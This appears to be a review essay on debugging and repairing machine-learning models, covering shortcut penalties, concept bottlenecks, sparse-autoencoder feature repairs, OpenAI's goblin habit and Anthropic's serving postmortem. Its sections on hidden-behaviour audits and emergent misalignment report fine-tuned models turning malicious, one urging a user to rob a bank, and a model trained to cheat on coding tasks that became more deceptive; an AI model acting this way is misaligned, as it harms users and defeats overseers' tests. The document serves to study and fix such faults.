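Asking a model about its behaviour is no more dependable when the behaviour arose naturally than when it was planted. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and both improved. In a separate test, they trained each of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, once on data about itself and once on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. The researchers found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

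Wang and her co-authors also planted faults that a medical model might plausibly pick up by accident. One made a model more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, and another made it choose a lower dose if the patient was Asian. They trained the models only on the final answers, so the written reasoning was not part of the planted fault. An agent then audited 163 of these models. When the agent had only black-box access, its success closely followed how often a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.79. All three white-box tools that the researchers tried helped the agent with the bias about race, but one of them, steering, made it worse at finding a bias about age.

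Developers can also test for a behaviour they suspect by briefly training a small part of the model on examples of it, as Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) do in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. This reveals whether the model already has the behaviour, even if the developers don't know what triggers it. The method worked on planted behaviours and also exposed some natural ones in open models of 27 to 35 billion parameters. It can only test for behaviours that developers already suspect, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

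## Experiments that turn a diagnosis into a repair

A developer who finds a hidden behaviour still has to remove it. In the pneumonia model, a doctor could delete the term for asthma and leave the rest unchanged, but a neural network has no such term. Researchers have instead tried changing the network's training, its intermediate results or its internal features.

To judge a repair, one needs to know what the researchers changed, how they measured success and what else the change damaged. The explanation deserves credit only if it made a difference, but few researchers have tested whether someone without it could have made an equally good repair.

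### Penalising wrong reasons

Once a heat map has shown that a network relies on a hospital tag, a developer can train the network again with a penalty for using the tag. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a term to the training loss:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{small parameters}}$$

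Here $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network assigns to class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A person sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 to mark part $d$ of the example as irrelevant, and leaves it at 0 otherwise. The middle term grows when a small change to a marked part would change the network's predictions.

The factory's lamp shows why this can work. Suppose a model gives each photograph a score of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ stands for the crack and $x_2$ for the bright lamp. In the training photographs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. The usual penalty on large parameters would split that sum equally between the crack and the lamp. But the gradient of the score with respect to $x_2$ is $w_2$, so a penalty on that gradient moves nearly all the weight to the crack.

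Ross and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits, each with a small grey patch added in a random corner. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained in the usual way was 99.6 percent accurate on the training pictures but only 55 percent on the test pictures. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 percent, the same as for a network trained on clean digits.

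Marking the images takes work. In a toy dataset with two equally good rules, the researchers had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5 percent of the data, to switch the network from one rule to the other, though 50 were enough when every training batch included marked images. Choosing the strength of the penalty, $\lambda_1$, is also difficult, because developers usually choose such settings by checking accuracy on held-back data, which may contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda_1$ until the terms for right answers and right reasons are about equal. If $\lambda_1$ is much too high, the network does no better than guessing.

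They also tried a version for developers who don't know what to mark. This version trains a network, finds the parts of each input with the largest gradients, and trains another network with a penalty for relying on those parts. Repeating this produces several networks that rely on different parts of the input, and an expert picks the one with the best reasons. On the digits, one repetition raised accuracy back to that of a network trained on clean pictures, although some later networks began to use the patches again. On a collection of online posts about religion, test accuracy was unstable.

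It is unclear how much the gradient penalty improves on simpler repairs. Anyone who can mark the grey patches can also paint over them and train an ordinary network. Ross and colleagues argue that a soft penalty is better than deletion when the marks are imprecise, but they don't test this. A network can also depend on a patch even when the gradient there is small. If it already gives its answer a probability close to 1, a slight change to the patch may have no effect even though a large one would reverse the answer.

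Researchers have removed some shortcuts without any explanation method. Lee and colleagues describe language models that were supposed to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but could often answer from only one of the two. Researchers removed this shortcut by filtering the training data, by adding altered examples and by changing the training procedure. Lee and colleagues hope better interpretability would reveal such shortcuts with less trial and error.

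### Correcting named concepts

A concept bottleneck model lets a person correct a wrong intermediate step without retraining anything. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the calculation into two parts:

$$\hat{c} = g(x) \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

In the main example, $g$ takes a knee X-ray and predicts ten concepts, such as the presence of bone spurs. $f$ then predicts the severity of arthritis, on a scale from 0 to 3, from those concepts alone. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can change that concept, and $f$ recalculates the grade.

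The researchers used data from 36,369 knee X-rays. Before any corrections, the models had a root-mean-square error (a typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors) of 0.42 to 0.44, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. Correcting two concepts reduced the error to about 0.3.

No doctor worked with the model, although Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to medical experts who edited its predictions. Koh and colleagues replaced the model's predicted concepts with the values already recorded in the dataset, most of which came from a single radiologist. Radiologists also use these concepts to assign the grade, so it isn't surprising that correct concepts lead to better grades. A radiologist who can correct the concepts could grade the knee herself. Koh and colleagues say that only careful studies of people could show whether a doctor and a model together do better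 than either alone.

Correcting the concepts can even make the answer worse. When the researchers gave the concepts very little weight during training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The value labelled "bone spur" apparently no longer represented exactly that in the rest of the model. Another version, with a simpler $f$, predicted concepts and grades about as well as the others but gained less from corrections, and the researchers don't know why. Because accuracy doesn't always reveal such problems, a developer who wants to rely on corrections has to test their effect directly.

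These corrections also change one answer without changing the model. If a similar smudge appears on the next patient's X-ray, the model may make the same mistake. A lasting repair would require retraining $g$, and a record of past corrections could help with that.

The bottleneck gives some protection against shortcuts from the start. Koh and colleagues put each of 200 bird species against its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network misidentified 63 percent of the birds, compared with 48 to 50 percent for the bottleneck models. A concept such as wing colour occurs in several species, and so against several backgrounds, which means the background predicts the concept less well than it predicts the species. But on normal pictures the bottleneck models misidentified only 20 to 24 percent, so the shuffled backgrounds still caused many errors.

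Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, avoid labelling concepts by hand. They use GPT-4 to list the features of each class and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to identify which features appear in a picture. Their model uses general features to recognise a dog and more specific ones to recognise a Tibetan mastiff. They report higher accuracy than earlier similar models, and people found the explanations more interpretable. Neither result guarantees that correcting a concept will improve the answer, as Koh and colleagues' experiments show. The risk that a correction won't help may be greater when nobody has checked that each concept means what its label suggests.

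### Switching off features for gender

A sparse autoencoder finds features without anyone naming the concepts first. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use such features in a repair method called SHIFT. They apply it to a classifier that is meant to infer people's professions from their biographies but relies on their gender.

Suppose that every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. As with the crack and the lamp, the data can't show which of the two properties the classifier should use. SHIFT gets this information from a person. It begins by splitting the language model's internal values $x$ into features and an error:

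$$x = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction among the internal values, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. The method then finds which features affect the classifier's answer. A person reads the texts that activate these features and decides which are irrelevant to the task. For example, she might switch off a feature for female pronouns but keep one for hospital wards.

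Marks and colleagues report that switching off the features makes the classifier generalise better. This is one of the cases where explanation helps most, because a person's judgement can replace examples missing from the training data. A developer with many biographies of male nurses and female professors could retrain the classifier on those instead, and would have less need to understand the features.

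The judgement won't always be easy. A feature for midwifery, for example, may carry information about both profession and gender, so switching it off would remove some of each. Any information about gender in the error $\varepsilon$ will also remain after the repair, because the autoencoder has not captured it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) maps the features behind a profession classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the maps include errors that affect the answer.

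Lee and colleagues also warn that if gender and profession are correlated in the autoencoder's training texts, a feature that seems to link them may have a different function in texts where they aren't. A repair based on that feature could then fail in the cases it was meant for. The developer therefore still needs a few texts about male nurses and female professors to test whether the repaired classifier works.

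### A model that became malicious

The most detailed comparison of repairs comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it malicious on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money, the model trained on bad advice about cars told them to rob a bank.

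To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's activity before and after the harmful training. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, then steered the model with each one. Steering adds a multiple $s$ of a feature's direction $d$ to the model's internal values $a_t$ at every token (a word or part of a word):

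$$a_t \leftarrow a_t + s\,d$$

A positive $s$ strengthens the feature and a negative $s$ suppresses it. The researchers found ten features that strongly affected misalignment. The most powerful was especially active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the faulty models less malicious. These two effects are much better evidence that the feature causes misalignment than the texts that activate it.

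Later in 2025, in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupré la Tour examined the features that the harmful training had weakened. The feature that had weakened most is normally very active where the assistant's reply begins. Restoring this "assistant persona" repaired the models better than suppressing the toxic one.

The researchers also tried an ordinary repair, which was to fine-tune a faulty model on correct examples. The table compares the results.

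| Repair | Malicious answers that remained | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the toxic persona | Almost none after training on insecure code, more after bad legal advice | Researchers allowed up to 10% incoherent answers |
| Restore the assistant persona | Under 1% in all the faulty models | Under 1% incoherent answers |
| Retrain the insecure-code model on secure code | 0.1% after 35 training steps | Some other bad behaviours still above normal after 180 steps |
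| Retrain the insecure-code model on good health advice | 0.5% after 35 training steps | More insecure code than after retraining on secure code |

Retraining was quick and required no knowledge of the personas. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that it took 120 secure-code examples. Wang and colleagues give a more cautious figure of a few hundred. Steering needs no correct examples, but it requires a very large autoencoder and a change to the model's internal values every time the model runs. The summary also compares steering to a "blunt instrument", because the answers sometimes become incoherent or end abruptly. Of the features that repaired the faulty models, only the assistant persona did not increase incoherence.

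The model retrained on health advice almost stopped giving malicious answers, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. A developer who measured only malice might conclude that she had fixed the fault, even though much of the original bad training still affected the model.

The toxic persona feature was more useful for detecting the fault than for repairing it. The researchers trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. With 5 percent bad data, the feature was already clearly more active, although the models gave no malicious answers in the standard test. Such answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which passed the standard test but had become more deceptive in other tests. A developer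 who saw the rise in activity could have investigated before the standard test showed a problem.

Wang and colleagues say that the autoencoder led them to useful hypotheses faster than simpler methods did. But they acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew about the behaviour, could produce it reliably, and had copies of the model from before and after a short period of training. In AuditBench, by contrast, the investigating agent didn't know what behaviour to look for.

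### Estimating which features caused an answer

A feature can become much more active without causing the behaviour that concerns the developer. The developer may also have no sound earlier model for comparison. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) tried to solve both problems by estimating how much each feature contributed to a particular answer.

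Let $L$ be the loss for that answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. Take a feature with direction $d$. Its value at token $t$ of the prompt is $z = a_t \cdot d$, and its average value over many prompts is $\bar{z}$. The ideal test replaces $z$ with $\bar{z}$ and measures the change in the loss:

$$\Delta L = L(\bar{z}) - L(z)$$

If the loss rises, the feature was making the answer more likely. But the test requires a separate model run for each feature, and the autoencoder has about two million.

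The researchers therefore use a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near its current value. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$, the slope of that line is $g_t \cdot d$. Replacing the feature's value with its average moves it by $\bar{z} - z$. The change in loss is roughly the slope times the distance moved:

$$\Delta L \approx (g_t \cdot d)(\bar{z} - z)$$

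A single gradient calculation can estimate this for every feature. If a feature is 3 units above its average and the slope is −0.2, the estimated change in $L$ is $-0.2 \times (-3) = 0.6$. If $L$ is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, removing the feature would make the answer about 45 percent less likely. A feature at its average value gets a score of zero, even if it could strongly affect the model when active.

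The approximation is good only if the slope stays about the same throughout. On a flat stretch, the estimate will be near zero even if removing the feature would move the model off that stretch and change its answer. Ross and colleagues' penalty has a similar weakness because it also relies on gradients.

To isolate a bad behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected a good and a bad answer to each prompt from the same faulty model. They calculated the difference between each feature's scores for the two answers, then averaged it over all the pairs. They tried this with 35 pairs from a model trained on bad health advice, and with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, the 100 features this method ranked highest included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 whose activity differed most between the faulty model and a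 sound one.

The same feature ranked first in both cases, and it is most active on emotionally charged political writing. Strengthening it in models without these faults increased misalignment by 53 percent and the unwanted endorsement by 40 percent. Suppressing it might repair both faults, but might also make the model worse at discussing politics.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not compare their method with retraining. This omission is important because the method starts from pairs of good and bad answers, and a developer who has such pairs could instead train the model to prefer the good ones. Thirty-five pairs might be too few, but Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a small number could be enough.

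### Where to make the change

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested, for individual facts, whether a model should be repaired at the place where a diagnosis locates the problem. Their results are the main evidence against this seemingly natural approach.

Causal tracing is a method for finding the layers of a language model that store a fact. Suppose the model correctly completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". The researcher adds noise to the model's internal values for the words "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" much less likely, and then restores the original values one layer at a time. If restoring a layer makes "Paris" likely again, that layer appears to hold the fact.

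An editing method can then change the parameters of one layer so that the model gives a different city. If tracing shows where the fact is, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results didn't help in choosing which layer to edit. They also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. For one kind, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the edited layer's number was a far better predictor.

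A possible reason is that each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that later layers use. If layer 5 contributes "Paris", a developer can change the answer to "Rome" by editing layer 5 or by making layer 8 cancel "Paris" and add "Rome". But the edit at layer 8 may leave the old fact available to layers 6 and 7, so the developer should check whether "Paris" returns when she asks about the tower in other ways.

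These findings show that even a correct account of where a model stores information may not identify the best place to change it. They cover only one method of locating facts and a few methods of editing them, so they don't show that diagnosis is useless for repair. SHIFT and OpenAI's steering experiments depend less on the assumption that the two places are the same, because the researchers changed the features they had identified and measured the effects.

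### Corrections written by language models

Some of this work could take much less effort if AI agents made the repairs. *From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026) describes MARICL, a system in which language models write corrections for models that predict from tables of data. The original model stays in place, and the corrections are short formulas that a person can read.

The system first calculates the residual for each training example, which is the correct value minus the prediction. A language model reads the examples with the largest residuals and suggests what the original model is missing. It then turns the suggestion into a formula, examines the cases that the formula still gets wrong, and revises it several times. For a numerical prediction, the simpler version of the system adds the corrections together as follows:

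$$\hat{y}(x) = f(x) + \sum_k \alpha_k(x)\,\Delta_k(x)$$

Here $f$ is the original model and $\Delta_k$ is correction $k$. The weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1. A correction gets more weight if it performs well and if $x$ resembles the examples it was based on.

One task is to predict how much protein a test-tube reaction will produce. In Rezaei and Krishnan's example, the true yield is 0.72 and a linear model predicts 0.58. The language model notices that predictions are too low when two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, are both plentiful, so it proposes adding half their product. After a revision, it also adds a term for folinic acid that levels off at high concentrations:

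$$\Delta_1 = 0.5 \times \text{NAD} \times \text{spermidine} + \frac{0.5 \times \text{folinic acid}}{0.5 + \text{folinic acid}}$$

With concentrations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the formula gives 0.4675. Its weight for this reaction is 0.28, and a second correction contributes almost nothing, so the new prediction is $0.58 + 0.28 \times 0.4675 = 0.711$. The formula is easy to read, but a reader also needs the weight to see what the system does, because the unweighted formula would add more than three times the missing 0.14.

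Across the protein dataset, the corrections raised $R^2$, the share of the variation in yields that the model explains, from 0.41 to 0.65. The same language model reached 0.35 when it predicted the yields directly.

Rezaei and Krishnan also found that MARICL predicted better than methods that learn from the residuals without a language model, such as a small neural network and an automatic search for formulas. It beat the best competing method of any kind on five of the eight real datasets, but none of these leads was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The results therefore support the claim that MARICL improves the original model, but they don't establish that it is better than the best black-box alternatives.

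A test on synthetic data shows that MARICL can find real structure that its language model could not have memorised. The target depended partly on the product of two variables and on a third variable whose effect levelled off. MARICL raised $R^2$ from 0.37 to 0.91, while XGBoost, a strong black-box method, reached 0.79. Every correction MARICL kept, on this task and on a similar classification task, contained both hidden effects and no irrelevant variables. However, the researchers ran each task only twice.

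A convincing explanation could still be wrong. When Rezaei and Krishnan shuffled the names of the ingredients in the protein data, the system still produced a fluent biochemical explanation. Two people without specialist knowledge flagged 80 of 100 such corrections as suspect, while three language models flagged between 55 and 69. The researchers recommend that an expert review the formulas before anyone uses them in a new field.

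MARICL's correction formulas failed most seriously on new batches of the protein experiment that used a different laboratory protocol. They improved predictions in only 2.7 percent of comparisons on those batches, and the average error increased, whereas they improved predictions in 95.3 percent of comparisons on new batches that followed the original protocol. The automatic search for formulas also did poorly under the new protocol, but its corrections still helped in 13.5 percent of comparisons. A developer who tested MARICL's formulas only on batches from the original protocol would have approved a change that increased the average error under the new one.

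MARICL's agents learn mainly from the original model's mistakes, and their debugging produces the readable formula. The system therefore doesn't test whether an explanation of a faulty model would help an agent repair it.

### Scoring explanations by the repairs they lead to

EvalXRL, the benchmark that Rachum and colleagues propose, would test this on faulty game-playing and control agents, but it is still a design without results. It would score a coding agent's repair as

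$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where each $P$ measures how well a version of the system performs. The main score has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Suppose a controller for cooling a data centre earns 90 points when it works properly and 40 when it is faulty. If the coding agent gets it back to 75, the score is 0.7. If a coding agent without any explanation method scores 0.6 on the same fault, the explanation gets credit for only 0.1.

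This comparison matters because some of the planned faults may be visible in the code. In one, the system collects treasure on a grid, and the experimenters change its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. The discount factor sets how quickly a reward loses value with each step of delay. At 0.3, a treasure worth 10 points that is five steps away counts for $10 \times 0.3^5 \approx 0.02$, while a treasure worth 1 point that is one step away counts for 0.3. The system therefore settles for small treasures nearby. An explanation might reveal this short-sightedness, but a coding agent that can read the source code might notice the unusual number without one.

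The design also separates the difficulty of diagnosis from the difficulty of repair. Rachum and colleagues expect that even the coding agents given a description of the fault won't always restore full performance. If they are right, better explanations alone would not fix every fault.

Earlier evidence is mixed. Rachum and colleagues cite one study in which access to a standard debugger helped language models repair ordinary software, and another in which detailed records of a program's execution helped in only two of six combinations of model and dataset. They also cite LEGIBLE, a method that diagnosed and repaired agents without retraining. It increased one driving agent's reward by up to 273 percent, but the study did not compare explanation methods.

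The benchmark's results will depend on the details of its tests. The planned faults are artificial and may leave out common problems such as errors in data pipelines. A language model's training data may already describe many of these planned faults. The same explanation method could also score higher with better instructions.

Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault. They expect this to happen when a method accurately reports a symptom that isn't the cause, and the coding agent tries to fix the symptom. If the agent's changes reduced the cooling controller's performance from 40 points to 30, the main score would be 0, the same as for no repair. The researchers therefore also plan to report the score without its lower limit, which would be −0.2 in this case.

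## Evidence from development teams and deployed systems

Researchers have interviewed development teams about how they use explanations, and a few companies have described how they traced particular faults in their own models. Development teams work on faults that nobody planted, with whatever tools they know, whereas in a benchmark like the one Rachum and colleagues propose, the experimenters choose the fault, the tools and the measure of success.

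### What teams say they do

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations had used explanations. These organisations were companies, universities and other non-profits, and most were members of the Partnership on AI.

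Engineers used most of the deployed explanations to debug models they had built. People affected by a model's decisions rarely saw an explanation. Of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues list, five served engineers and three served loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators. Feature attribution was the most common method, usually using Shapley values, the basis of SHAP.

Engineers at an organisation that makes software to recognise drivers' facial expressions used heat maps on small sets of videos to work out why the software had reported smiles that weren't there. They also found that a detector for raised cheeks focused on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. But the organisation had about 100 million video frames, and an engineer who spent one second on each heat map would need more than three years without a break to view them all. Averaging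 the maps doesn't help, since the same pixel can show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next.

Another organisation applied influence functions to insurance prices, hoping to show drivers which past customers had most affected their premium. The calculation was too slow, and it often picked out the same few unusual drivers for everyone. Over half of the organisations favoured influence functions for tracing an output to training examples, but only one had deployed them.

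A third organisation, which works with lenders, preferred Shapley values to LIME partly because LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. The choice may have been sound, since other researchers had found LIME's results unstable. But choosing a debugging tool because its explanations match intuition is risky, since a surprising explanation may be the first sign of a bug.

These interviews are good evidence that some engineers use explanations for debugging, but they don't show how many bugs the engineers found that way. The organisations judged their explanations by properties such as whether the scores add up to the model's output, not by whether a repair followed. Most of the data scientists without explanation tools said they struggled to debug poor performance, and some hoped that explanations would help. However, Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, led those interviews, and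 the interviewers routinely asked whether explainability would help with the difficulties people had named.

For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, the team that had run the bird classifier study, interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 organisations for about an hour each. The interviews started from a model's failures instead of from explanations. Participants read about an intern's model that recognises rooms for blind people, looked at its errors and some sample pictures, and described how they would decide whether to deploy it.

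The researchers had built several faults into the scenario. For example, the intern had trained the model on bright, professional photographs from the web, whereas users would take ordinary pictures at home. Only two participants worried about how such differences would affect the model. Three-quarters of the 14 participants with more computer vision experience discussed looking for hidden failures only when the interviewer prompted them.

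Participants mostly studied the error counts, looked through pictures, changed something and planned to train the model again. Only three described testing a suspected cause before changing the model, for example by masking part of a picture. Participants generally did not mention published debugging tools. Heat maps, also called saliency maps, were almost the only explanation method they used. Some used them to look for shortcuts, but others used them as a last check before release or to show clients that a model was sensible. One participant said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." That person would have accepted the factory's model B without looking at its heat maps.

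### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Bhatt and colleagues asked who reads the explanations that organisations have deployed, while Balayn and colleagues asked what people use when a model fails, so both studies could be right. For example, if 20 of 100 teams with faulty models used explanations, 15 for their own engineers and five for customers, then 75 percent of the teams using explanations would use them for engineers, but only 15 percent of all the teams would debug with them.

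Both studies also found that engineers used heat maps mainly as a quick check on whether a model looked sensible. Heat maps came from research too, so the 2023 study doesn't show that practitioners ignore research altogether. Neither study can give the true percentages, because Bhatt and colleagues relied heavily on one organisation's members, and Balayn and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and professional networks. The practitioners in the second study also described what they would do with an imaginary model, which may differ from what they do at work.

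Both studies also predate most of the language models now in use. The developers of those models can search enormous records of training and of users' conversations, and in one well-documented case these records were enough to find the cause of a fault.

### How OpenAI traced its goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI examined its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. The increase didn't look alarming at the time, but the habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

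| What OpenAI compared | What it found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's language before and after the launch of GPT-5.1 | "Goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% |
| Responses in the optional "Nerdy" personality with all responses | Nerdy gave 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions |
| Training rewards for answers to the same task, with and without creature words | The reward for a nerdy style favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets |
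| Mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions | They rose by nearly the same proportion in both |
| Contents of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | Many examples contained "goblin" or "gremlin" |

The second comparison narrowed the search dramatically. Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives the relative rate:

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78$$

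Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. This did not yet prove that training was the cause, because the Nerdy instructions called for playful language, which might well include goblins.

The comparison of rewards was better evidence. During reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to be higher for answers that mentioned creatures, and differences in subject could not explain this because the task was the same.

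The remaining third of goblin mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but goblins became more common without those instructions too. For example, if mentions tripled from 3 to 9 percent of Nerdy answers, they might also have tripled from 0.1 to 0.3 percent of other answers. OpenAI concluded that the style had carried over. It also said the habit could reinforce itself, because the model's answers become training data and the next round of training makes the model more likely to mention goblins.

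### Four repairs for one habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. But this removed only the instructions that most often triggered the habit. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Removing the reward alone would have stopped the share of goblin examples from growing, but a new model would still have learned from those already in the data. If OpenAI had only filtered the data, the reward would have brought the habit back. It had to judge which creature words to filter, and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons belonged to the same habit, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

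These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added a stopgap instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which was to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, for users who enjoy the goblins. The instruction suppresses the mentions of creatures but doesn't change the model's parameters.

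The account does not include a test of the repair, the last step of debugging. OpenAI would need to count mentions of creatures in the output of a later model trained without the reward and on the filtered data. The evidence that the reward started the habit is strong but indirect. OpenAI could test this diagnosis more directly by training two small models that differ only in the reward.

None of the reported steps used the model's internal values, although OpenAI researchers had already published latent attribution, a method for linking bad answers to internal features. The method probably would not have helped much. A feature for mythical creatures would have confirmed that the model was inclined to mention goblins, which the counts already showed, but OpenAI would still have had to find the reward that caused it. However, this fault was unusually easy to count because it appeared as particular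 words, whereas no single word identifies an answer that flatters the user or subtly favours one group of patients over another.

### Faults outside the model

A language model can also start giving worse answers even when its parameters haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three serving faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Cause | Effect |
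|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, from 5 August | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted text, from 25 August | A wrong setting on some servers | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Faulty choice of words, from late August | A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips | Confirmed in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

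The cause of the compiler bug was outside the model, so it would have been a mistake to look for it inside. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and separate code then chooses one. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that this code sometimes dropped the most likely token, so they added a workaround. The immediate cause was that some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.3999, for example, are identical in the 16-bit format but different in the 32-bit one, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most likely.

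In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, which made a fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes return completely wrong results. The software could therefore pick a bad token even when the model's probabilities were good, and a tool that explained those probabilities would not have revealed the bug. The bug also came and went depending on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were switched on, so trying to investigate it could hide it.

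Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small faults are also hard to distinguish from chance. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each of 1,000 test questions correctly, the typical random variation in its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8 percent of the questions went to the wrong servers and the model got every one of those wrong, its score would fall by only 0.64 points. A team that looked at one such test would probably see nothing unusual.

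Some users had a much worse experience than average. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Once a request had reached the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. Other users noticed no change, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy controls also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

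User reports nevertheless prompted the investigation and helped the engineers separate the three faults. The engineers corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes and replaced the fast method with an exact one. They could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic also decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. A team can also diagnose faults this way, by sending identical prompts to different servers. If one server gives consistently worse answers, the model itself is probably not the cause.

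### Looking inside Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has also used white-box tools on faults that came from training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model's release, describes a pattern called "answer thrashing". In one example from training, the model worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. In its written reasoning, the model went back and forth between the two numbers, blamed a demon, and ended with 48.

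The correct answer was 24, but the problem was mislabeled in the training data, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48. Anthropic often saw this pattern when a label was wrong. White-box tools supported the diagnosis. Researchers traced the answer to an internal feature for saying "48", which was already active while the model read the problem. They also used an activation oracle, a version of Claude trained to describe internal activations in words. It described the problem as familiar, with a standard answer of 48.

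The written reasoning had already shown the conflict, and anyone who solved the problem could see that the label was wrong. The tools added evidence that the model had memorised the wrong answer rather than made an arithmetic mistake. This affects the repair, because fixing a memorised label means correcting the data, and more training on arithmetic wouldn't help.

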